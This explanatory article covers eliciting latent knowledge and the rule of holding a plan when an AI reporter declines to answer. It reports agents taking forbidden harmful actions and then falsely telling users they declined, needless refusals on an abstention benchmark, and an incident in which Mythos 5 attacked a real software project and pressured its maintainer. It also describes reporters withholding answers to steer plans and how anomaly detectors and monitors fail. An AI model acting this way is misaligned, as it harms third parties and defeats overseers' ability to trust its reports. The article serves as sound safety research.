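# Falling back to conservative action when an AI reporter declines to answer

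## What happens to a plan when the AI asked about it gives no answer?

In some designs for overseeing AI systems, one part of the system works out a plan, another part answers questions about what the plan would do, and the plan goes ahead only if the answers are good. Sometimes the question-answering part gives no usable answer. It may return "I don't know", a confidence too low to rely on, or a flag that the case is abnormal. Falling back to conservative action means that the operators treat such a *no-answer* as a reason not to run the plan, and do something safer, the *fallback*, instead.

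The idea grew out of work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a trained model to report facts that it uses in its computation but that its ordinary output does not show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. No published system contains the kind of question-answerer ARC wants, so the design is easiest to follow in ARC's thought experiment.

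### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (devices a computer uses to act on the building). The owner does not know how to combine them to stop a clever thief, so an AI system controls them while the owner watches through a camera.

The *predictor* takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The *planner* searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search that predicts a video for every sequence, scores each video with a model trained on human ratings, and keeps the sequence whose video scores highest.

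The weakness is that people rate the video rather than what happens in the vault. A plan that keeps the diamond in place and a plan that lets a thief swap it for a good fake can produce the same video, and nothing in the search favours the first. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a strong enough planner may find a way round any set of sensors, and partly because they think it a bad sign if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is meant to guard it.

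They look inside the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its calculations must include the hacking somewhere. The *reporter* is an extra output attached to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer human questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The reporter needs labelled examples to train on, and people can label only what they understand. The obvious first attempt is to have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can easily spot any tampering. The reporter is then trained on people's answers about these cases, called the *easy set*. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly on the easy set will also answer correctly about plans nobody can follow.

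Two different reporters would answer every question in the easy set correctly. The *direct translator* reads the predictor's internal picture of the world and converts it into human terms. In one of ARC's examples, the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, and the translator searches those points for the diamond and returns "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The *human simulator* ignores this picture and returns what a person watching the predicted video would believe. On the easy set people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favour either. If the labels contain mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

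The human simulator and the direct translator answer differently only on the plans that matter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes two worlds with identical video. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second. ARC had offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals, and the problem stayed open.

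Letting the reporter answer "I don't know" does not solve this. A human simulator can also decline to answer, but it will do so when a person watching the video would be unsure. If a theft is hidden well enough to leave that person in no doubt, the simulator will confidently answer yes.

### The execution rule

The operators run the plan if the reporter gives a trusted yes, and don't run it if the reporter gives a trusted no or no answer. Most of the difficulty is in establishing trust, because the operators need some reason, from the reporter's training or from tests of it, to believe a yes about a plan they cannot check.

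Suppose a thief is in the building and the planner offers three plans. The predicted video for each plan shows the diamond on its pedestal all night.

The door plan drops a steel door between the thief and the diamond. The reporter answers "Yes" when asked whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal, and the operators run the plan.

The screen plan lets the thief slide a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The reporter answers "No", so the operators reject the plan without having to find out how the trick works.

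The long plan consists of forty thousand small adjustments to locks, magnets and air pressure. The reporter answers "I don't know", perhaps because the predictor's forecast is uncertain, or perhaps because the plan does something to the diamond that the question's wording doesn't clearly cover. The operators do not run this plan either, because they cannot tell whether the diamond would be safe or destroyed.

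| Reporter's answer | The plan would be harmless | The plan would be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted yes | The plan runs, rightly | The plan runs: a *false approval* |
| Trusted no | The plan stops: a *false hold* | The plan stops, rightly |
| No-answer | The plan stops: a *false hold* | The plan stops, rightly |

The bottom two rows lead to the same decision, but a "no" is evidence against the plan, while an "I don't know" may show only the reporter's limits. That difference matters when the operators decide what to do next. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, Flint, Garriga-Alonso and Miles don't make this distinction. Their reporter answers only YES or NO, and a NO may be wrong.

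### A cautious reporter and a cautious action

The word "conservative" does two jobs in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Flint and colleagues call a reporter conservative if it never answers YES when the true answer is NO, though it may answer NO when the true answer is YES. They connect this to deciding whether to press "Execute" on a plan whose consequences nobody understands, when a wrong YES is the error that allows harm.

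A conservative action changes the world only a little, or slowly, or in ways people can undo. Christiano and colleagues use the word in this sense in an appendix about changes that might slowly derail human judgement without anyone noticing, such as a slightly different atmosphere. They want an AI that cannot tell which changes are dangerous to "act sufficiently conservatively", for example by shielding people from some changes or by agreeing with other AI systems to go slowly.

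A conservative reporter does not guarantee a conservative action. In the earlier example of the long plan, the reporter declined to answer and the operators put the plan on hold, so nobody made a false approval. But the thief is still in the building, and if the fallback is to leave every actuator still, the thief leaves with the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center ran into the same difficulty in its follow-up work. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, also from 2022, recasts the reporter's question as whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, the one that explained its appearance in the training cases. The same kind of check could flag a model that has begun to behave well or badly for a new reason, and the operators could then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. But the Center warns that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown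 could cause a catastrophe, and people may have no way to supervise the flagged case properly. So the fallback needs its own safety argument, beyond the fact that the plan was not run.

### How much of the rule is ARC's

The execution rule is a use that somebody makes of a reporter, and ARC's 2021 report contains only part of it.

Christiano and colleagues describe the veto in the main text. They write that evaluators could avoid choosing plans that tamper with the camera if they could ask whether the video shows what is really happening. From a single "no", they would know that something was fishy, whether or not they understood the tampering.

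An appendix describes what ARC would do if someone handed it a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare. ARC would train many reporters, on different data and with different training penalties, and treat an action as problematic if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails elsewhere has most likely failed by imitating human judgement, so an alarm that no human would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. Christiano and colleagues add that this argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms, or for differing from one another for the sake of it. They say in a note that without the group of reporters they would probably advocate a much more conservative approach, which they do not describe.

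The report doesn't say what to do when the reporter answers "I don't know", names no fallback for a held plan, and never states that a plan needs a yes to run. The last omission is harmless if the reporter can answer only yes or no, because any answer that isn't a no is a yes. But if the reporter can decline to answer, a pure veto lets the long plan run because nobody objected to it, while the execution rule stops it.

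ARC's fullest account of how answers could steer an AI does not use this kind of gate. In that scheme, a person asks the reporter what would happen to them over the next 24 hours under various actions, then picks the future version of themselves (or someone else) they would most trust to decide. That delegate picks the next one, and so on down a long chain, and the AI chooses the action it predicts the last delegate would like. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a rough illustration of why modest answers might be enough, and list several unsolved problems with it.

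A reader's comment under the post by Flint and colleagues comes closest to the full rule. The commenter proposes that the reporter answer "ambiguous" when the question has no clear answer. A planner searching for a plan that gets the answer "Yes, the diamond is safe" can then steer towards outcomes where the answer is clear, without the reporter having to decide the strange ones.

### What ARC counts as success

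ARC judges a solution against an *unaligned benchmark*: the system that developers would build with the same resources if they ignored safety. In the formal statement the benchmark is an architecture M_θ with adjustable parameters θ, a loss function ℒ(M_θ) that scores its errors, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters θ* with a low loss. For the SmartVault, this could be the plain video predictor. A solution supplies a modified model that keeps the same inputs and outputs and can also answer a question Q in ordinary language. Training it must take a similar amount of computation. The finished model then has to meet three conditions:

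- It runs in similar time to the benchmark M_θ*.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to ℒ(M_θ*).
- When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

ARC puts "know" in quotation marks, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of it. They go by informal signs, which are whether the question is about something plain and external, such as where a diamond is, whether some feature of the model's computation tracks that thing, and whether the tracking helps the model reach a lower loss. They think this is good enough for now because the reporters that existing methods might produce fail in ways nobody would dispute.

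They do not discuss how "I don't know" scores on the third condition. On a natural reading, the score depends on what the predictor has computed. If the calculation plainly contains a thief leaving with the diamond, "No" is a better answer than "I don't know", and the reporter fails. If the calculation doesn't settle the question, "I don't know" may be the best answer. But the condition applies to each answer separately, and the other two cover the predictor's speed and accuracy, so none of the three measures how many good plans the operators would have to put on hold.

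That count matters because a reporter that always declines never causes a false approval but also never lets a plan run. The vault is then exactly as safe as its fallback, and the planner contributes nothing. Flint and colleagues face the same problem, since a reporter that always answers NO is conservative for every question. They therefore also require the reporter to answer YES to at least one case outside the easy set. Any design built on the execution rule has to keep both the harm it lets through and the useful work it gives up acceptably low.

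ARC has a practical reason to care about the second. People could avoid the danger by never building systems that choose plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems will work too well for everyone to abstain, and that somebody will deploy them despite the risk. People will still be tempted to do so if an overseen system falls far behind the unaligned benchmark. This shortfall in results, speed or computation is the *competitiveness cost*, and it depends on how often the reporter declines and how good the fallback is.

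### Narrow elicitation

ARC aims for what it calls *narrow* elicitation, which requires the reporter to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and only when the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. This excludes borderline cases and unfamiliar concepts.

Christiano and colleagues argue that this concession may sacrifice little, though it looks large. They compare a good future to the guarded diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. In a world that is going well, people are clearly alive and healthy. Once that has become ambiguous, something has already gone wrong, so nobody needs the reporter to settle the ambiguity correctly. Under the execution rule, the operators would reject a plan that leads to such a situation.

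The argument assumes, as ARC openly states, that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy even while an AI pursues complicated plans. If every useful plan involved ambiguous situations, the rule would hold them all back.

Some of ARC's examples show where the border is. In one, an AI's model of the world contains only shifting physical fields, and a person asks the AI whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though nothing in the AI's model stays the same from one moment to the next. If somebody has swapped the chair for a look-alike, it is plainly wrong to answer that nothing has happened to it, even if the swap used methods no human understands, because the person needs to know *why* the chair looks the same.

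The reporter does not have to explain the swap. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", or an admission that something beyond human understanding had occurred, as long as the reporter did not present the ordinary story as true. Under the execution rule, either answer stops the plan because neither is a trusted yes.

Sometimes a better question removes the ambiguity. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the object counts as a strawberry, but it is much clearer whether it came off a strawberry plant. If somebody disputes what counts as a strawberry plant, the questioner can ask where the plant came from, back to a time before the AI had done anything odd. Operators who ask about origins may therefore get an answer more often than those who ask about labels. Flint and colleagues are more doubtful about identifying where a human concept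 stops applying, arguing that a system that can do this must already know a good deal about what people value.

Narrow answers can also miss one kind of harm. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the universe full of paperclips writes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. The viewer was fed, unhurt and exactly who they appeared to be throughout, so every narrow question about them gets a truthful and reassuring answer. Christiano and colleagues put this case outside narrow elicitation. They hope to catch it by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the viewer beforehand, and noticing that in nearly all of them the viewer does not end up caring about paperclips. They call the idea a best guess that needs much more work. Until someone does that work, operators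 can get truthful, reassuring answers to every question they thought to ask about a plan they would have wanted to stop.

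## Why does a reporter decline, and do present models know when they should?

At least four things could have caused the reporter to answer "I don't know" about the long plan, and each needs a different fix.

### Four causes of a no-answer

Christiano and colleagues analyse the SmartVault with a simplified predictor that makes the causes easier to separate. The predictor is a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Some variables describe large-scale facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others describe small details, such as the voltage on a wire. Given the video so far, *v*, and the plan, *a*, the predictor computes the probability P(*z* | *v*, *a*) of each combination *z* of values for the remaining variables.

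The direct translator converts a state *z* into human terms; call this conversion *f*. The probability it gives to the diamond staying on the pedestal is the total probability of all the states that translate that way:

*p* = Σ P(*z* | *v*, *a*), summed over every *z* for which *f*(*z*) = "on the pedestal"

The operators might require *p* to be at least 0.99 before they count the answer as a yes. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be much messier than a Bayes net. They use the Bayes net as a test case because a training method that fails on something so simple probably won't work on real predictors either.

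A reporter may decline because the predictor lacks the information needed to answer. Suppose the camera shows the thief carrying a closed bag that may contain a drill. The predictor gives the drill a probability of 0.4, and the plan works only if there is no drill, so *p* is 0.6. The reporter has read the predictor correctly, but the predictor contains no more certain answer to report.

The question may also have no clear answer in human terms. Suppose a plan keeps the diamond from the thief by crushing it to powder and pressing the powder into a new stone on the same pedestal. The predictor forecasts every step with near certainty, but *f* has no value to return, because people have never settled whether the new stone would be the same diamond. More computation wouldn't help. The operators would do better to ask whether anything will damage the diamond tonight, since the answer is plainly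 yes.

Third, the case may be unlike the training cases. Suppose the diamond stays on its pedestal throughout the easy set, but a new plan lifts it into a ceiling compartment while the thief is in the room, then lowers it again. The predictor has computed where the diamond will be, and the question is clear. But training fitted *f* only to diamonds at rest, so nobody has evidence that *f* works here, and the reporter flags the case as abnormal.

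The reporter may also have the answer and withhold it. In the screen plan, the predictor has computed that the thief slides a picture in front of the camera. The probability *p* is close to zero and *f* covers the case, but the reporter still returns "I don't know". A human simulator does this without any motive whenever the predictor has computed a theft but a person watching the video would be unsure. Training that rewards refusals in the wrong places could have the same effect.

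ARC asks for honest answers only where the right answer is "unambiguous and known by the model". A reporter may therefore decline when the predictor doesn't know the answer or the question is ambiguous, but it may not withhold a clear answer that the predictor knows.

The ceiling plan is harder to classify. The predictor has the answer, so on a strict reading the reporter falls short of what ARC wants. But the reporter is still honest, because the flag correctly indicates that nobody has shown *f* to be reliable there.

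The operators read the same three words in every case.

| Cause | What the predictor has computed | What might produce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not enough to settle the question | More sensors, or more time |
| Vague question | The facts, but the question's words don't fit them | A better question |
| Unfamiliar case | The answer, in a region where nobody has tested the reporter | More training cases |
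| Withholding | The answer, which the reporter can read | A different reporter |

Withholding an answer can do harm even though the execution rule stops the plan whatever the reporter's reason for declining. The operators would have learned from a "no" about the screen plan that the planner had begun to propose plans that fool the camera, and an "I don't know" hides this. Selective silence also gives the reporter influence over which plan is carried out. If the planner offers five harmless plans and the reporter says yes to one and declines to answer about the rest, the reporter has in effect chosen the plan without making a false statement.

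### Telling withheld knowledge from ignorance

The output alone can't show whether a model lacks the answer or is withholding it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example from language models. A character in a story may give the same wrong answer to a factual question either because the model writing the story doesn't know the right one, or because the model thinks the character doesn't know it or would lie. ARC suggests this as an exercise for people who build tools to look inside models. Given many cases with one of these causes, the tool should recognise when a new case has the other.

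Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built models with this kind of gap on purpose. They fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions so that a model made systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained *linear probes* on the models' activations, which are the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes a prompt. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to predict the right answer. The probes, especially those on the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

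A model's activations can contain an answer that its output doesn't reveal, and a simple probe can sometimes recover it. But a probe is much more limited than a reporter. It handles one kind of question, and it scores every input, so it declines only if somebody sets a threshold. The models also had no incentive to hide anything, since they had only learned to imitate a character who uses a bad rule.

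A probe's failures are also harder to interpret than its successes. If a probe reliably recovers the right answer on new questions, the information must be in the activations. If it returns a score near the middle, the model may not have the answer, or may have it in a form the probe can't read. Operators could therefore use a probe to catch a reporter withholding something, but not to prove that an "I don't know" was sincere.

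ARC's reporter would have to answer open questions in words. One way to build it is to train a second language model to describe the activations of the first. But the second model can write a fluent description whether or not the activations support it, so a fair test would include questions that can't be answered from the activations. For example, an experimenter could delete a digit from the prompt before the first model reads it, then ask the second model what the digit was. If the second model invents an answer, it will be right about one time in ten. If it declines on these prompts and answers correctly on matched prompts that still contain the digit, its refusals track whether the information is available, at least for digits.

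### Mechanistic anomaly detection as an automatic no-answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids asking the reporter whether it is sure. As the previous section mentioned, it asks whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The procedure that the Alignment Research Center outlines would run like this in the SmartVault:

1. Collect cases in which the predicted video shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
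2. Find an explanation of why the predictor's internal computation produces such videos.
3. Take a new plan whose predicted video also looks good, and check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the plan, and treat the flag as a no-answer.

Step 2 relies on a safe-looking video being a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, cameras at different angles have to agree, and the stone has to look the same from one moment to the next. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflecting from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the stone between two frames, the video stays the same, but this explanation no longer holds because the arrangement has changed.

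ARC also states the problem generally. Let *g*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will look safe. Over the trusted cases, *g* varies around an average E[*g*]. For a new input *x*\*, the detector must determine how much of the difference *g*(*x*\*) − E[*g*] comes from the usual sources of variation in *g* and how much comes from something new.

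This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A plan for a night with a power cut might be an unusual input, but the detector should pass it if the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as before. It should flag an ordinary-looking night if the diamond appears for a new reason.

The standard is very strict. ARC considers a thief who replaces the diamond with a copy accurate to the position of every atom. The normal explanation fails even then, because atoms in a diamond usually stay in place when small disturbances can't shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything in place. ARC counts this in the method's favour, since it suggests that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

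But a cleaner who picks up the diamond, dusts the pedestal and puts the diamond back also causes a huge disturbance that leaves everything in place, as does the plan that hides the diamond in the ceiling. The procedure can't distinguish a harmless new reason from a harmful one. A narrow explanation will produce many false holds, while one broad enough to include the cleaner may also include some thefts. The method also doesn't help if no available test can tell the mechanism behind a theft from the one behind a safe night.

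ARC acknowledged two other obstacles when it described the approach in 2022. First, it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove from a physics simulator's weights that a diamond present at one moment will probably be there at the next. ARC was looking for a weaker kind of argument that new information could overturn. Second, even with a definition, someone would have to find the explanation inside a large network. ARC thought this would be "quite difficult", with a good chance of being impossible.

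### What happened with "quirky" models

Researchers have also tested simpler detectors that don't use explanations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, looked for statistically unusual activations. They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on question sets adapted from Mallen and colleagues. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob.

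The detectors were trained only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. They then had to separate Alice from Bob on the hardest quarter, with names that were not in their training data. This resembles the reporter's position, since people can vouch for the easy cases and need help with the hard ones.

One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. If *μ* is the average of the activations on the trusted questions and Σ describes how those activations vary together, the distance of a new case *x* is

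*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

This measures how far *x* lies from the average trusted case, and counts a deviation as larger if trusted cases rarely vary in that direction.

Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen Bob case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice case. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The best result for each kind of question was:

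| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Arithmetic (five sets) | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because one can pick the best detector and the best layer of the network only after seeing the results. Averaged over question sets, the best detector that used only trusted cases scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Detectors that could also learn from a batch of unlabelled test cases did better, at 0.936 and 0.791, but they need the batch first, so they wouldn't work for a vault that has to stop the first theft.

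No detector worked on every task. The detectors did badly on Llama partly because it had not really learned Bob's behaviour on some sets, so there was little to detect. But they also did badly on the population and sentiment questions, where it had learned the behaviour. The science questions had a different problem, which was that almost all of the easy ones had the answer "true" and almost all of the hard ones "false", so even Alice's cases looked unusual.

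Results were better in an earlier version of the test, where every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version, but a detector could do well on it by noticing the name. When the researchers used many names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed about the same on every set but one. The higher scores had come partly from the names, which would not help a detector spot a real theft.

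Another detector measured how much a model's answer changed when the researchers rephrased the question and added a suggestion that the answer was no. This is a common way to estimate a model's uncertainty, but on Mistral it scored 0.506, no better than guessing. A model can answer consistently while following a bad rule, so operators who rely on a confidence threshold to catch abnormal cases may catch very few of them.

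A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would raise many false alarms if the scores of normal and abnormal cases followed bell curves of equal width. Set to catch 90 per cent of the abnormal cases, it would also flag about 43 per cent of the normal ones. To catch 99 per cent, it would have to flag about 80 per cent of the normal cases, and the vault would spend most nights on its fallback. Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may help where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and better tests. Their test was also easy in one respect, because no planner was searching for cases that the detectors would miss.

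### Do agents stop when they should?

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, faces a decision closer to the operators' own. It can go ahead, refuse or ask for clarification. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 17 models on whether they recognise from the instructions and the tools' results that they shouldn't proceed. The same model does the work and decides whether to stop, so there is no separate reporter, and nobody reads its activations.

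It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should act on the first task in each pair. The second is identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25 per cent on average. Liu and colleagues scored the tasks that change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, by checking the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message.

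Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7 per cent. Models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act, and abstained on 59.1 per cent of those where they should not. If the two skills were independent, these averages would give a paired score of about 48 per cent, which is close to the actual 45.7. This suggests that models that are good at finishing tasks are not much better than others at noticing when they shouldn't start.

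The benchmark gives only an upper limit on how often agents refused needlessly, because an agent can fail a should-act task either by refusing or by trying and failing. On average, at most 19.4 per cent of these tasks ended in a needless refusal, and the true share is probably well below that. The limit is 9.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.5 per cent for Opus 4.7, the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Two models with the same paired score would therefore give operators quite different mixes of false approvals and false holds.

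Models did best when they lacked a suitable tool, a problem that is hard to overlook, and passed 67 per cent of those pairs. They did worst when they met conflicting evidence, passing 28 per cent. That is discouraging for the SmartVault, where disagreement between two cameras is the kind of sign that ought to make a reporter hesitate.

The failures varied in seriousness. In 17.8 per cent of the should-abstain runs, the agent didn't take the harmful action but never said that it was stopping. An execution rule can tolerate this, because silence doesn't count as approval. In 19.7 per cent, the agent went ahead with the action. In 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer five million dollars and failed only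 because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Models were no better at abstaining when a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that altered the environment and 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for information. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned that sign to the agent. Simple ignorance can't explain those failures, because the agent had the information and continued anyway.

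Newer models are not reliably better at abstaining. Later Claude models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and later Gemini models by 22, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. Each model attempted each task only once, and the test did not include newer systems such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Opus 5, so the exact ranking matters less than the gap between how well models act and how well they abstain.

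The benchmark also does not cover all four causes of a no-answer. Tasks with ambiguous instructions resemble vague questions, and tasks with conflicting records resemble cases where the predictor doesn't know the answer. Other tasks carry a known risk, so a reporter should answer "no" rather than "I don't know". None of the pairs tests whether a model withholds something it has worked out.

### A correct answer that did not stop the action

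An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters who acts on the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the company's usual cyber safeguards off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

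In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the incident in simulation. They let the model act and also asked it directly about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. While acting, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

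The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic repeatedly restarted the original run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In a separate assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of a different Mythos 5 scenario. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real targets.

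Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked, so this is not plain ignorance, nor is it quite the withholding described earlier. Perhaps the model made the judgement only when the question prompted it, or perhaps it made the judgement during the task and then reasoned its way around it. The attacks and the answers fit either explanation, and the practical consequence is much the same for an operator deciding whether to let an action through.

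Asking before acting can work if something other than the acting model enforces the answer. A model that both answers and acts can answer that an attack would harm real people and still continue it. Under the execution rule, software outside the model would ask the question before each action that reaches the internet and block the action unless it received a trusted yes. In many of the situations Järviniemi and colleagues studied, the model's own answer would have been enough to stop the attack.

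The question should also go to a fresh copy of the model that doesn't see the acting model's reasoning. Otherwise the copy receives the claim that the maintainer is simulated as part of the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make monitoring harder, because a person or program reading the reasoning sees an apparent excuse for each step. It probably helps to ask a plain question, such as whether this account belongs to a person outside the test, rather than whether the action is allowed. Timing also matters, because the agents that cancelled flights and then noticed the contradiction would have passed any check at the end.

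None of this makes the answer trusted in the sense the execution rule requires. Operators would need to know how often the model's answer is "no harm" when the plan is a real attack, and how often it flags harmless work. The model also produces this answer in the same way as everything else it writes, whereas a reporter of the kind ARC wants would read the computation behind the plan. A model that had only learned which answers people find reassuring could pass the same check and then attack.

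## Can a reporter that may decline be both safe and useful?

A reporter that always declines is useless. The difficulty is to train one that approves some plans people can't check but is guaranteed never to approve a plan wrongly. Flint, Garriga-Alonso and Miles worked out what a training method that achieved this would make possible, and came to believe that no such method exists.

### Safety and generalisation

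They start from a question with a definite yes-or-no answer in every case, where a case is a situation together with a plan. People can answer the question perfectly for cases in the easy set, and can recognise whether a case belongs to that set. In their version of the SmartVault, the easy set contains the cases whose plans use only one actuator.

The training method receives a finite number of easy cases with error-free labels, and a record of everything the predictor computed about each one. It has to find a reporter that reads such records and meets two requirements:

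- Safety: the reporter is conservative, so it never wrongly answers YES.
- Generalisation: the reporter answers YES to at least one case outside the easy set, which makes it *helpful*.

A NO can mean that the plan is harmful or that the reporter can't tell. A reporter that always answers NO fails the second requirement. So does one that passes every easy case to a person and answers NO to everything else, however many easy cases there are.

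The method only has to succeed when the predictor does "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of its record would meet both requirements. For example, two particular neurons might be active together only when the diamond is in the vault. Flint and colleagues don't define "simple". A looser definition would count more predictors as useful, but it would also give the method more functions to search.

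### The iteration argument

Flint and colleagues argue that requiring even one extra YES is a very large demand, because the operators can run the method again on its own results.

Suppose a reporter trained on one-actuator plans answers YES to some two-actuator plans. The safety requirement guarantees that these answers are right, so the operators can add the new cases to the easy set and trust their labels as much as the human ones. They then train a new predictor, perhaps with other sensors, and run the method again. The second reporter must also answer YES to at least one case outside the enlarged easy set. The operators keep both reporters and approve a plan if either answers YES. Since no reporter ever gives a wrong YES, the combination doesn't either, however many rounds the operators run.

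The process stops only if the operators can't find another predictor that does useful computation. Flint and colleagues assume that the operators can always find one while unanswered cases remain. Under that assumption, if another round would change nothing, the collected reporters must answer every case correctly. The operators would then have an oracle for plans of any complexity, having started with labels for one-actuator plans.

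Flint and colleagues see no contradiction in a reporter that may decline being both safe and useful, but they don't believe it is possible, because people extend concepts to new cases in ways that depend on their goals. Their example is a paragliding event that sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence, and the people there had to decide which group the pilot belonged in. Several answers would have been sensible, and they chose one that suited their goals. Similarly, an oracle that could judge every strange thing a plan might do to a diamond would have to extend the concept "diamond" in the way its owner would want. But its training labels covered only plain facts, such as whether a diamond was in a room, so Flint and colleagues ask where it could have got information about the owner's goals.

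The same puzzle is why they doubt that a reporter could recognise where a concept stops applying. In reply to a reader, they imagine robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, though. The reporter would have to decline to call the mirrored dog healthy, yet accept that the mirrored diamond is still in the vault.

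Flint and colleagues hoped to turn this into an impossibility proof but did not succeed. They also did not prove that the repeated rounds ever reach the all-knowing end point.

### Objections to the iteration

Readers of the post found several weak steps. One pointed out that the process could make progress in every round and still not get far. For example, the reporters might approve plans up to a complexity of 0.5, then 0.55, then 0.575, with each gain half the previous one. Every round would meet the generalisation requirement, but the limit would never pass 0.6. Flint and colleagues accepted that they may need a stronger requirement, such as answering a fixed percentage of the remaining cases in each round, which would make the argument apply to fewer methods.

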